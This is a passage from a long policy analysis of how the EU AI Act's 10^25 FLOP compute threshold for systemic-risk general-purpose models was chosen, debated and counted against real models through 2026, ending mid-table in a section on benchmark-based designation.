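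Spain held the Council presidency that autumn and negotiated for the member states in the trilogues, the closed meetings where the Council, Parliament and Commission settle a law. Its papers to the other governments were confidential, but several are now public. One of them, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), is a note of 17 October. It offered only "potential landing zones" on foundation models, with no draft wording, although the decisive trilogue was already planned for 6 December.

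Their plan for the trilogue of 24 October had three tiers, like The Future Society's. An alliance of national AI associations, joined by the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other firms, summarised the plan in a protest statement, European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). All foundation models would have some transparency obligations, and "very capable" ones, which Spain proposed to identify by compute, would have more. A separate tier would cover widely used systems, with thresholds for the number of business or retail users.

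After that meeting, agreement on tiers seemed close, and the Parliament dropped the idea of uniform rules for all foundation models, according to *AI Act at risk* (2023), a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The presidency followed with a draft in early November. On 8 November the Parliament's lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, sent colleagues their reaction, with a first set of criteria for identifying the most powerful models.

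Then France, Germany and Italy objected to the whole approach. In a joint paper, reported in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023), they asked for codes of conduct with no sanctions at first. France had a promising developer in Mistral AI, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that kept the tiers but introduced codes of practice for models with systemic risk. But negotiators made no progress on foundation models when they met again on 27 November, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. On 1 December France still wanted "regulated self-regulation", while some other governments had become more flexible, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023).

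The three large member states were arguing about whether to have binding rules for these models at all. The exact compute threshold was a detail by comparison, so it is not surprising that little of the reasoning about it survives.

### From 10^26 to 10^25 in eight days

On 28 November the Spanish presidency of the Council of the European Union sent the ambassadors a new text with two automatic triggers, either of which would be enough. A model would count as having high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP, and as having a significant impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.

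The presidency gave the ambassadors no reason for choosing 10^26 when it explained the proposal. Anderljung and his co-authors had used the same figure as their example in July, and the US government had put it in its executive order on AI at the end of October. The presidency may well have borrowed it, though its explanation mentions neither source. The nearest thing to a rationale is in the draft definition of a model with systemic risk, which says that the outputs of such models "may not be known and understood" at the time of release. That is a reason for caution about the most advanced models, but it doesn't justify any particular number.

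Eight days later, on 6 December, the negotiators had the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), which lowered the threshold to 10^25 and specified that it applied to the "cumulative" amount of compute. Having 10,000 business users no longer had any automatic effect. The drafters moved that criterion to an annex of factors for the authorities to weigh when designating a model, so hastily that the annex still contained the old wording of the presumption in brackets.

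The Future Society's second publication, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), shows what was at stake in the choice of exponent. Its staff wrote it for the final trilogue and reported that negotiators were debating figures anywhere from 10^21 to 10^26. Using Epoch AI's database among other sources, they counted the private-sector models above each line:

| Line (FLOP) | Models above it | Providers | Investment needed per model at the line |
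|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 10 | 6 | €61 million |
| 10^25 | 2 | 2 | €234 million |
| 10^26 | 0 | 0 | €1,993 million |

The two models above 10^25 came from OpenAI and, subject to confirmation, the American start-up Inflection. The study put GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 in one table and 2.15 × 10^25 in another. By the study's count, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered no existing model, and 10^25 was the highest power of ten that would cover GPT-4.

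None of the negotiators published an account of why the figure fell by a factor of ten, but the two drafts suggest a bargain. The November text required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods. The December text required this only of providers of models with systemic risk, who also had to carry out adversarial testing and report energy use. The negotiators dropped the automatic trigger for user numbers as well. The Parliament may have got the lower compute line in return for these changes. This reading is plausible, but the public record has nothing firmer.

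On 7 December, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report that the negotiators had provisionally agreed on a threshold of 10^25. The figure was unchanged in the political agreement on the whole Act, reached late on 8 December.

### How the Commission explained the figure

At a press conference the following Monday, officials said they had chosen the criterion to include important generative AI models, according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*. They did not say which existing models qualified. They said companies were "best placed" to judge that, and that no one had written the rules with particular companies in mind. In its questions and answers on the Act, published that month, the Commission said that GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini were above the line.

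Outside experts differed slightly on which models would qualify. Deutsch (2023), in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT*, reported for Bloomberg that experts thought only GPT-4 would automatically qualify. The law professor Philipp Hacker counted GPT-4, possibly Gemini, and perhaps one or two others. Google had announced Gemini on 6 December, the date of the compromise text, without disclosing its training compute.

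The Commission's explanation of the number is credible. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models, so a drafter who wants a matching compute threshold would find the most advanced model and set the threshold a little below the compute used to train it. But the drafters therefore fitted the threshold to GPT-4, so GPT-4 being above it is not evidence that the threshold is in the right place, and nothing in the procedure shows that risk changes at 10^25. Kutterer called the definitions tautological in structure and found it unclear how the EU's figure related to the higher one in the July 2023 paper.

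OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 was the best available evidence of how a model above the line differed from those below it. Kutterer reviewed the risks it describes, from false statements to weapons proliferation, and concluded that most had already appeared in smaller models. The new risk came from connecting GPT-4 to other tools, which let it find dangerous substitutes for things its safeguards would have withheld. Self-replication remained hypothetical. This suggests that GPT-4 differed from the models just below it in degree rather than in kind.

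### The case for 10^24

Two days after the trilogue deal, Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, called the threshold of 10^25 FLOP too high and urged the Commission to lower it to 10^24 by delegated act. The lower threshold would cover GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard, which in his view already showed systemic risks. He was more worried about models that anyone can download, because users can easily remove their safeguards, and he recommended banning the open release of capable models of around 10^23 FLOP.

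To support his claim that smaller models were already dangerous, Hacker pointed to malware, biological and chemical terrorism, and the ease of removing safeguards, but he cited no measurement that put the boundary at 10^24 either. His proposal also fit poorly with the definition the negotiators had just agreed, which referred to "the most advanced" models. It would have covered GPT-3.5, which was clearly behind GPT-4. A threshold of 10^24 makes sense for finding every model that could do serious harm, but 10^25 was the better choice in December 2023 for finding the most advanced ones.

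Hacker also argued that the lower threshold would cost little, relying on The Future Society's cost study. The organisation's staff estimated the cost of complying with the Parliament's June 2023 rules, which they considered the most demanding of those proposed. For a model of 10^24 FLOP, they estimated €362,500 for five extra people to run internal tests for three months, about €101,000 for outside evaluators and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total was around €824,000, or 1.34% of the investment in the model. The share was 0.22% for GPT-4 and 0.07% for a model of 10^26 FLOP.

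These percentages depend heavily on what the company has to spend anyway. About two thirds of the €61 million investment at 10^24 is one year's staff costs, which The Future Society set at half of OpenAI's wage bill for 2022. A small European laboratory would spend less on staff, so compliance would take a larger share of its budget. But even with wages left out of the investment entirely, compliance comes to only about 4% of it. The conclusion that large developers could afford the rules therefore holds up fairly well, at least for the costs the study counted. The study left out the cost of launch delays and of safeguards that a company would have to add after finding a problem. A low compliance cost also does not show that a model needs the scrutiny.

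### The case against any compute line

Google lobbied against the tiers in October 2023 with a paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. The company accepted that scale and capability went together when the design, training method and data stayed the same, but argued that in practice all of these kept changing. It cited Meta's LLaMA and Mistral 7B, small models that performed surprisingly well, and models that learn from the outputs of larger ones. It also described two imaginary models that a compute threshold would treat alike, even though only one of the developers had checked the data and tested for safety throughout.

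Most of Google's argument was sound, but one of its examples was poor. The paper credited LoRA with maintaining performance with less compute, but LoRA adapts an existing model, and someone still has to train the original. The comparison of the two imaginary models is also a weaker objection than it looks, because the tiers decided which developers had to test. The careful developer would have had little trouble meeting that requirement, and the careless one needed it.

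Google wanted the EU to rely on performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars, and to leave the details to voluntary codes. It admitted that such tests were neither common nor well defined, and that capability was still not the same as risk. Google's approach was better in concept, but a regulator could not have applied it in December 2023.

The European AI Forum went further than Google and denied that compute correlates with capability, except that a model with more compute may be larger. The scaling studies had already refuted this. The Forum also mistook the proposed total number of operations for a speed in operations per second. It suggested sorting models by openness. Providers that published their model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations, while outsiders would regularly test closed models. This rule would have favoured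 several European firms and exempted the models whose safeguards, according to Hacker, were easiest to remove.

In the last days of the talks, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) made a different objection, arguing that governments should base scrutiny on a model's demonstrated impact on society. It listed possible proxies for impact, including the number of paying customers, applications built on the model, total users of those applications, and queries. It named no threshold because companies disclosed too little about how people used their models, but it wanted the AI Office to set one and revise it quickly.

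The Stanford group compared models to scientific papers in response to the objection that no one can track the use of freely downloadable models. An author cannot see who reads a paper, but an index can count its citations. If developers had to declare which models their products depended on, a regulator could count those declarations in the same way.

This proposal comes closest to what most people would mean by a systemic effect, and it would have covered a model of average ability that thousands of firms relied on. But a provider would have faced the stricter duties only after its model had spread and perhaps done harm. The infrastructure for counting also did not exist, and the group would accept other criteria if no good measure of impact was ready by 2025 or 2026. The following summer, *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, by Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, compared the proposal with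 the final law. It found that both had two tiers and shared many criteria, but that the law made compute the default and included market impact only among the alternatives.

### The American line at 10^26

The US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to the government and share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. In March 2024, Jack Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* worked out the tenfold difference in money terms. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which trains models of this size.

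Clark used the hardware-based method in reverse to estimate what a training run at each threshold would cost. An H100 with a peak speed of 2,000 trillion operations per second and 40% utilisation performs 2.88 × 10^18 operations an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 34.7 million chip-hours, which cost $69 million at $2 an hour. Clark added 50% for failed runs and other mishaps, which gave about $104 million for the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP and $10.4 million for the European threshold of 10^25. He wrote that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but that many had spent more than $10 million, including, he guessed, Mistral. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected.

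Clark's figures are probably too low, because he assumed the chips would calculate in an 8-bit number format, which is twice as fast as the 16-bit format. Meta's published chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B work out at about 8.1 million for every 10^25 FLOP, compared with his 3.5 million. At his price of $2 an hour, the compute for a model at the EU's threshold would cost about $16 million. The Future Society's estimate for the same amount of compute is much higher, at €234 million, because it assumed the company would buy its chips outright (€135 million), along with other hardware (€58 million), and pay a year's wages (€41 million). A company that rents its chips can reach the threshold for a small fraction of that. This weakens the idea that 10^25 by itself limited the rules to very large companies.

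In December 2023 Spain's secretary of state, Carme Artigas, said that Mistral would probably escape the stricter rules because it was still at the research and development stage, as Deutsch reported. By August 2024 Epoch AI's estimates, which Bommasani and colleagues cited, put the training compute of the company's Mistral Large above 10^25 floating-point operations.

The American order also required only information from developers above its 10^26 threshold, while the EU attached the heavier duties of Article 55 to its lower one. Heim and Koessler's principle that crude measures should trigger light duties would suggest the opposite. The EU did give providers a right to object, which Kutterer thought might reflect how little anyone knew about the risks of such models. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, which removed the main point of comparison for the EU's threshold.

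### No impact assessment behind the number

The Commission normally publishes an impact assessment with a major proposal, setting out the evidence, the options and their costs. The 2021 assessment for the AI Act could not support a compute threshold for general-purpose models, because the proposal did not mention them. The assessment's best-known estimate was that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Its only connection with the debate about compute appears to be that The Future Society reused some of its figures on paperwork costs in 2023.

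The threshold entered the Act during the trilogues, and no EU institution is on record as having published an assessment of 10^25 or of the alternatives 10^24 and 10^26. Google had warned in October against hasty changes "without proper assessment, evidence, and discussion". It was right on this point, although its own preferred benchmarks had not been assessed either. The Future Society's cost study came closest to such an assessment, but it was written by a private group with a stated position, dealt with affordability, and recommended stricter rules from 10^24. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the figure, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

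## Counts of models since 2024: whether the line still picks out the most advanced

When negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, the threshold covered GPT-4 and perhaps two or three other models. It was meant to pick out the most advanced models, but by early 2025 it covered many that were no longer near the top, and at least one model near the top fell below it.

### Epoch AI's list

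The fullest public count comes from Epoch AI. Its researchers checked recent releases from the large laboratories, the leading entries in benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded open models. They found 33 models that developers had probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, counting each base model once and leaving out versions built on top of it. The list ends around the middle of 2025. Grouped by the year in which each model became public, it gives these totals:

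| Year | New models above 10^25 | Running total | Largest estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| 2024 | 17 | 21 | 3.8 × 10^25 (GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B) |
| 2025, to about June | 12 | 33 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) |

One or two models could move by a year, because companies announced them in December and released them later. The total is much less certain, because Epoch AI named another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out. The true figure for mid-2025 could be from about 30 to 55. Nine of the 33 have estimates below 2 × 10^25, so a modest error could put them below the threshold. Another eight, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute estimate, but Epoch AI judged from the model's quality and the developer's hardware that the training run must have been above the threshold.

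For about seven models, Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute it knew. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

The DeepSeek error points to a general weakness in the method, which assumes that every developer gets about as much out of its compute as its peers do. The method therefore overestimates the compute used by unusually efficient developers. The list is also a poor test of whether compute tracks capability, because some of its compute figures were estimated from benchmark scores.

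Most figures for the period since mid-2025 are projections, and they vary widely. The study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre (JRC) forecasts the number of models above 10^25 at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, with an uncertainty range of 25 to 2,007 models. In April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. Epoch AI identified Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

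The threshold no longer isolates the most advanced models, even if we count only the models firmly known to exceed it. By mid-2025 these included Inflection-2 from 2023, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 and a model from the oil company Aramco, none of which was near the top by then.

### Why the JRC's experts stayed with compute

The JRC's study came from a pool of 15 outside experts that the JRC and the AI Office ran from September 2024 to June 2025. The pool produced six reports on how to classify general-purpose models. The reports give their authors' opinions, and the Commission did not adopt them as its own. Jaime Sevilla, one of the compute report's four authors, directs Epoch AI, so the report and the list are not independent.

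Erben and colleagues recommended keeping a compute threshold because they thought the alternatives were worse. The advantages they listed, and their worry that developers can understate benchmark scores, largely match what Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024. Erben and colleagues also considered a threshold based on training cost, which would be about $7 million for a model trained with 10^25 floating-point operations. But the price of computing falls by a factor of roughly 1.35 a year, so the threshold would need regular updating, and it is unclear whether it should include salaries and failed experiments. The second objection has some force, since published estimates for a run of this size already range from $7 million to €234 million, depending on what they include.

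More importantly, Erben and colleagues advised using the threshold only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time. They advised against using it to track a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed to reach any given level. Their approach fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is also relative to the best models available. In the detailed part of the study, however, they aim to find the models with the most compute. This assumes that more compute means a more advanced model, and designation would have to handle any exceptions.

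### What reasoning models and DeepSeek did to the proxy

The study warned that this assumption was weakening. The scaling laws describe pre-training, which used almost all training compute until 2024. Erben and colleagues estimated that one later stage of Llama 3.1 405B's training, in which the model learns from example answers, took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training.

Small amounts of later training can still matter a lot. In one experiment the study cites, further training on high-quality synthetic data raised the score of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, tiny by current standards, from 45% to 68% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This took about 2% more compute. Erben and colleagues added that such small models seem less flexible than larger ones across different kinds of reasoning.

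Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering, brought the same effect to the most advanced systems. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent example. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Part of the models' ability comes from the computation they do while answering, as Hooker had warned, and the training that develops it can take little compute compared with pre-training.

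The training runs on Epoch AI's list stayed about the same size in 2024, and none with a compute estimate exceeded Gemini 1.0 Ultra from the year before. Yet Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. This is evidence against the idea that compute is the main difference between one generation of models and the next, though the comparison is imperfect because some models, including o1, have no compute estimate.

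The clearest test of the threshold comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It published the design of its model V3 in December 2024, with 37 billion parameters active at a time and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Six times their product gives an estimated training compute of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and reported that it performed about as well as o1 in mathematics, coding and reasoning. According to an estimate cited by Erben and colleagues, about 20% of R1's compute went into the later training, which brings the total to roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, still less than half the threshold. Epoch AI places o1 above the threshold. If that is right, the presumption covers o1 but not R1, even though the two models have similar ability.

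Erben and colleagues treated DeepSeek as an example of improving efficiency and thought the proxy had weakened but not failed. In their view, a model still needs a large amount of pre-training before the later techniques work. They thought compute thresholds would become useless if companies kept one base model and repeatedly improved it with further training that used little compute. They saw no sign of this, since total training compute was still growing by a factor of four to five a year. But R1 looks like an early case of it, and the growth figures mostly describe pre-training runs from before R1 appeared.

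Synthetic data causes a different problem, because a model that learns from a stronger model's outputs can pick up some of its ability with a fraction of the compute. Erben and colleagues would generally have left the compute used to generate such data out of the total, contrary to Recital 111, because other developers can reuse a finished dataset and nobody can reliably tell which model wrote it. Either way, the compute used to train the stronger model isn't counted in the total for the model that learned from it. A company could train one very large model, keep it in-house and sell smaller models that learned from it.

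### Arguments for a higher line and for a lower one

The study's executive summary recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and having the enforcement authority review it twice a year, with advice from technical experts. The authors thought 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They gave three reasons a threshold might have to move, not all in the same direction.

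Gains in algorithmic efficiency are a reason to lower the threshold. Ho and colleagues estimated in a 2024 study, which Erben's team cites, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in predicting text had halved about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14 months). If that rate continued, a developer in December 2026 would need only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP to match what 10^25 FLOP achieved in December 2023. Even at the slowest rate in the range, the developer would need less than 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate covers only pre-training, so reasoning models probably make the true figure even lower.

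The growth of the largest training runs is a reason to raise the threshold if it is meant to track the most advanced models. If the threshold had grown four- to fivefold a year since December 2023, the rate given in the study, it would now be about 10^27 FLOP. The two approaches lead to thresholds more than a thousand times apart. The lower one is close to 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission starts treating a model as general-purpose, and Epoch AI had already counted 81 models above that level by 2024.

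Limited assessment capacity is another argument for a higher threshold. Erben and colleagues stressed that regulators have few staff and that each thorough evaluation takes time and expertise. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the EU's evaluation unit at 36 people in July 2026. With 33 to 55 models above the line a year earlier, the unit had about one person per model at best. The worry is reasonable, although staff can concentrate on a few developers because most providers have several models. But a shortage of inspectors is a reason to hire more of them or to examine some models lightly, and it isn't evidence about which models pose systemic risk.

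The last factor, society's adaptation, is also usually a reason to raise the threshold, because a capability may become less dangerous as people build defences against it, sometimes with AI.

10^26 was an odd choice for a study meant to cover 10 to 20 models. Of the 25 models with a compute estimate on Epoch AI's list, only two exceed it: Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have covered 12 models, or up to 20 if all eight models without estimates were also above it. The study also discussed a moving threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run, which on the same list would have been 4.6 × 10^25, with six models above it. The best defence of 10^26 is that a threshold takes time to change, so it has to suit the period ahead. If training runs had kept growing as the study projected, 10^26 would have covered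 about the intended number of models by 2026.

Twice-yearly reviews also fit poorly with the EU's procedure for changing the threshold. The Commission must do it by delegated act, and the Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which either can extend by another three. An update could therefore take six months, a whole review period, to come into effect. The main text of the study leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, because algorithmic breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. Continuous assessment would help the Commission notice a problem sooner, but it would not shorten the legal procedure.

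The authors acknowledged that their advice was provisional, writing that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier. They advised raising the threshold because they believed training compute was growing faster than algorithms were improving, though they called this measurement highly uncertain. If algorithms were improving faster, they said, the threshold might have to come down, possibly with a cut-off date so that it did not catch old models.

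### How the Commission counts compute

In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission kept the 10^25 figure, explained how to apply it, and added two compute criteria.

The 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models also covers models that generate images or video from text. It is only indicative, so a model above it can still be too narrow to count, for example if it can only transcribe speech. Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora fall within the criterion, so their presence on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 is relevant to the Act.

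Under the one-third rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to exceed about 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk.

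DeepSeek's results suggest that the one-third threshold is too high to catch important modifications. If a fifth of R1's compute went into the later training, that stage used about a quarter as much compute as V3's pre-training. An outside company that turned V3 into R1 would therefore have stayed below the threshold, even though R1 competed with the best models in the world. DeepSeek made both models and would have to count all the compute itself, but the example shows that a threshold designed to find new models can miss the kind of modification that has mattered most since 2024. Another report in the JRC's collection proposed judging modified models by changes in their behaviour. This would address the problem directly, but behaviour is harder to measure than compute.

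The Commission stayed close to Recital 111 in deciding what to count, and it included the computation used to generate synthetic data. Erben and colleagues had proposed counting any computation that updates the final model's parameters or produces training material specific to that model. This includes generating a reasoning model's attempts during reinforcement learning, which can account for most of the computation. They gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and learning from it took about 10^11, so a rule that counted only learning would have missed the search, which used roughly 500 times as much computation.

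They also suggested that providers report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate, and that the geometric mean of the two determine whether a model is over the threshold, because the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The guidelines let a provider choose its method and require the estimate to be accurate within 30%.

To check what companies declare, the study proposes that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This check has the same flaw as estimating compute from benchmark scores, because an honest and very efficient developer would look like one hiding part of its training run.

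### The argument over the number in 2026

The July amendments to the Act left the 10^25 figure unchanged, despite the calls for an update that Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, and the AI Office began enforcing the rules with that figure in August. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it presented the Act's advisory forum with a survey of recent developments, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). A decision on the threshold would need that kind of material, but no decision has followed so far.

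A proposed safety bill in the United States would use the same cut-off of 10^25 FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November that this would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article put leading models at around 10^27 FLOPs, a hundred times higher.

Four days later Anthropic published evidence that this was wrong for most of its own models. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. He also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs, although compute remained "perhaps the most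 important resource". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 scaling-law study with his co-founder Sam McCandlish, who made the same points publicly that day.

According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish added that companies usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons and that releasing them would put Anthropic at a disadvantage. He said Anthropic had supported 10^26 as a starting point in a Californian law but had recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. Because Anthropic thinks its training is more efficient than its competitors', it expects the lower figure to affect it more than most of them. Its recommendation deserves some credence because the rule would cover more of its own models, though a low threshold also burdens smaller rivals, as Sacks complained.

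Anthropic did not say which models were under 10^26 or by how much. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the largest Claude models could still be above 10^26, since Anthropic said only that "most" were below it. Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series but now thought the models were smaller.

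The size of a single training run has become a weak sign of how large a developer is, although indicating developer size was one of the reasons for using compute. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At the chip-hours Meta reported for Llama 3.1 and a price of $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million, or less than 2% of that quarter's spending. The rest pays for serving customers, research experiments and other models.

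### What a line at 10^26 would have missed

Anthropic's disclosure makes it possible to judge the JRC study's main recommendation, which was to raise the threshold to 10^26. If the Commission had done so in time for 2026, the presumption would have left out most of the Claude models released that year, including some that were better than any earlier model and plainly had high-impact capabilities as the Act defines them. If Nesov's reading is right, it would probably still have covered Anthropic's largest models.

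The result would have been similar in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI has compute figures for seven models released in those months, and only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed 10^26. The threshold would have missed GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10^25), Claude Sonnet 4 (5.0 × 10^25) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4 × 10^25), all of which were close to the best available. Epoch AI estimated that Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, and Anthropic says such estimates are usually too high. If Opus 4 did not in fact exceed 10^26, the threshold would have covered only Grok-3.

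The disclosure also undermines the projection of 30 models above 10^26 by early 2027, at least if other developers have become more efficient too. Nobody outside the companies can check whether they have. Anthropic is the only leading American laboratory to have made such a general statement about its 2026 models, and it believes it is unusually efficient.

The models that the threshold missed would not have been legally exempt, since Article 51 covers models with high-impact capabilities at any level of compute. But without the presumption, someone has to show that a model has those capabilities, and the Commission has not set scores that would be enough to show it. In practice, classification would depend on the provider's own judgement or on the evaluation unit noticing the model.

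The present threshold of 10^25 does better on this test. Anthropic's support for it suggests that it would cover many of the models that 10^26 misses, though the company has not said whether any of its 2026 models also fell below 10^25. The drawback of 10^25 is that it also covers dozens of older and weaker models, whose providers have only a narrow right to object. Wrongly including an older model costs its provider money and takes some of the AI Office's attention, but a new model wrongly left out may get no outside scrutiny before release. With efficiency improving this quickly, raising the threshold to 10^26 would reduce the first kind of mistake but increase the second, which is more serious.

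## Benchmarks and user numbers as grounds for designation

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still be classified as having systemic risk. Its provider may find that it matches the most advanced models on suitable tests, or the Commission may designate it. Both routes require evidence other than compute, which EU lawmakers defined much less precisely than the compute threshold.

### The criteria in Annex XIII

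The EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* lists seven criteria that the Commission must take into account when it considers a designation:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens;
- the training compute, or a combination of stand-ins such as estimated cost, time or energy use;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each;
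- benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use;
- whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Commission must presume once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU;
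- the number of registered end-users.

The annex gives the criteria no weights, and the only figure it contains is 10,000 business users. Most of the criteria concern how developers built the model or how widely it has spread. Only one directly concerns what the model can do, and none mentions harmful behaviour. The Commission may update the list by delegated act. In its March 2025 questions and answers, the Commission gave capability evaluations, user numbers, scalability and access to tools as examples of grounds for designation.

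The presumption about business users settles only one criterion, the model's impact on the market. The Commission must still decide whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The presumption depends on how many firms have access to the model, whether or not they use it. On a literal reading, a model in a large cloud service's catalogue might reach the required 10,000 even if hardly any firms used it.

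It is unclear whether reach alone could justify a designation. Under Recital 111, a model should count as posing systemic risk if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the market due to its reach. But the binding definition in Article 3 covers only risks "specific to" high-impact capabilities, so the provider of a popular model without such capabilities would have a good argument against designation. User numbers are safer as supporting evidence for designating a model that is already close to the most advanced ones.

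On 14 October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (2025) announced its collection of six external studies, which includes the compute study by Erben and colleagues. Three others propose ways to apply the criteria on benchmarks and reach, and another deals with generality. The Act had been in force for more than a year by then and the code had been public for three months, so these studies cannot explain how either text was written, though the experts did comment on the Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Two of the studies take the code's third draft as a starting point, so the visible influence is that of the code on the studies.

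### Turning many scores into one

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, set out to make "high-impact capabilities" measurable. They combined benchmark scores with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for summarising many related measurements in a few numbers. It works like this:

1. Run many models, weak and strong, on every benchmark. Enter the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
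2. In each column, subtract the average and divide by the spread. This puts all the benchmarks on the same scale, whatever their difficulty.
3. Treat each model as a point whose coordinates are its adjusted scores, and find the straight line along which the points are most spread out. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so this line runs roughly from models that are weak at everything to models that are strong at everything.
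4. Use a model's position along the line, called the first principal component, as its capability score.

The score is the sum over all benchmarks of wᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ, where xᵢ is the model's result on benchmark i, mᵢ and sᵢ are the average and spread of the column for that benchmark, and the weights wᵢ give the direction of the line.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this on 33 models and four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, with ten answer options instead of four. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH level 5 contains the hardest problems in a mathematics collection, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. Their calculation gave each benchmark a multiplier, wᵢ / sᵢ, for results entered as fractions between 0 and 1. For OpenAI's GPT-4o it works out like this:

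| Benchmark | Multiplier | GPT-4o's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
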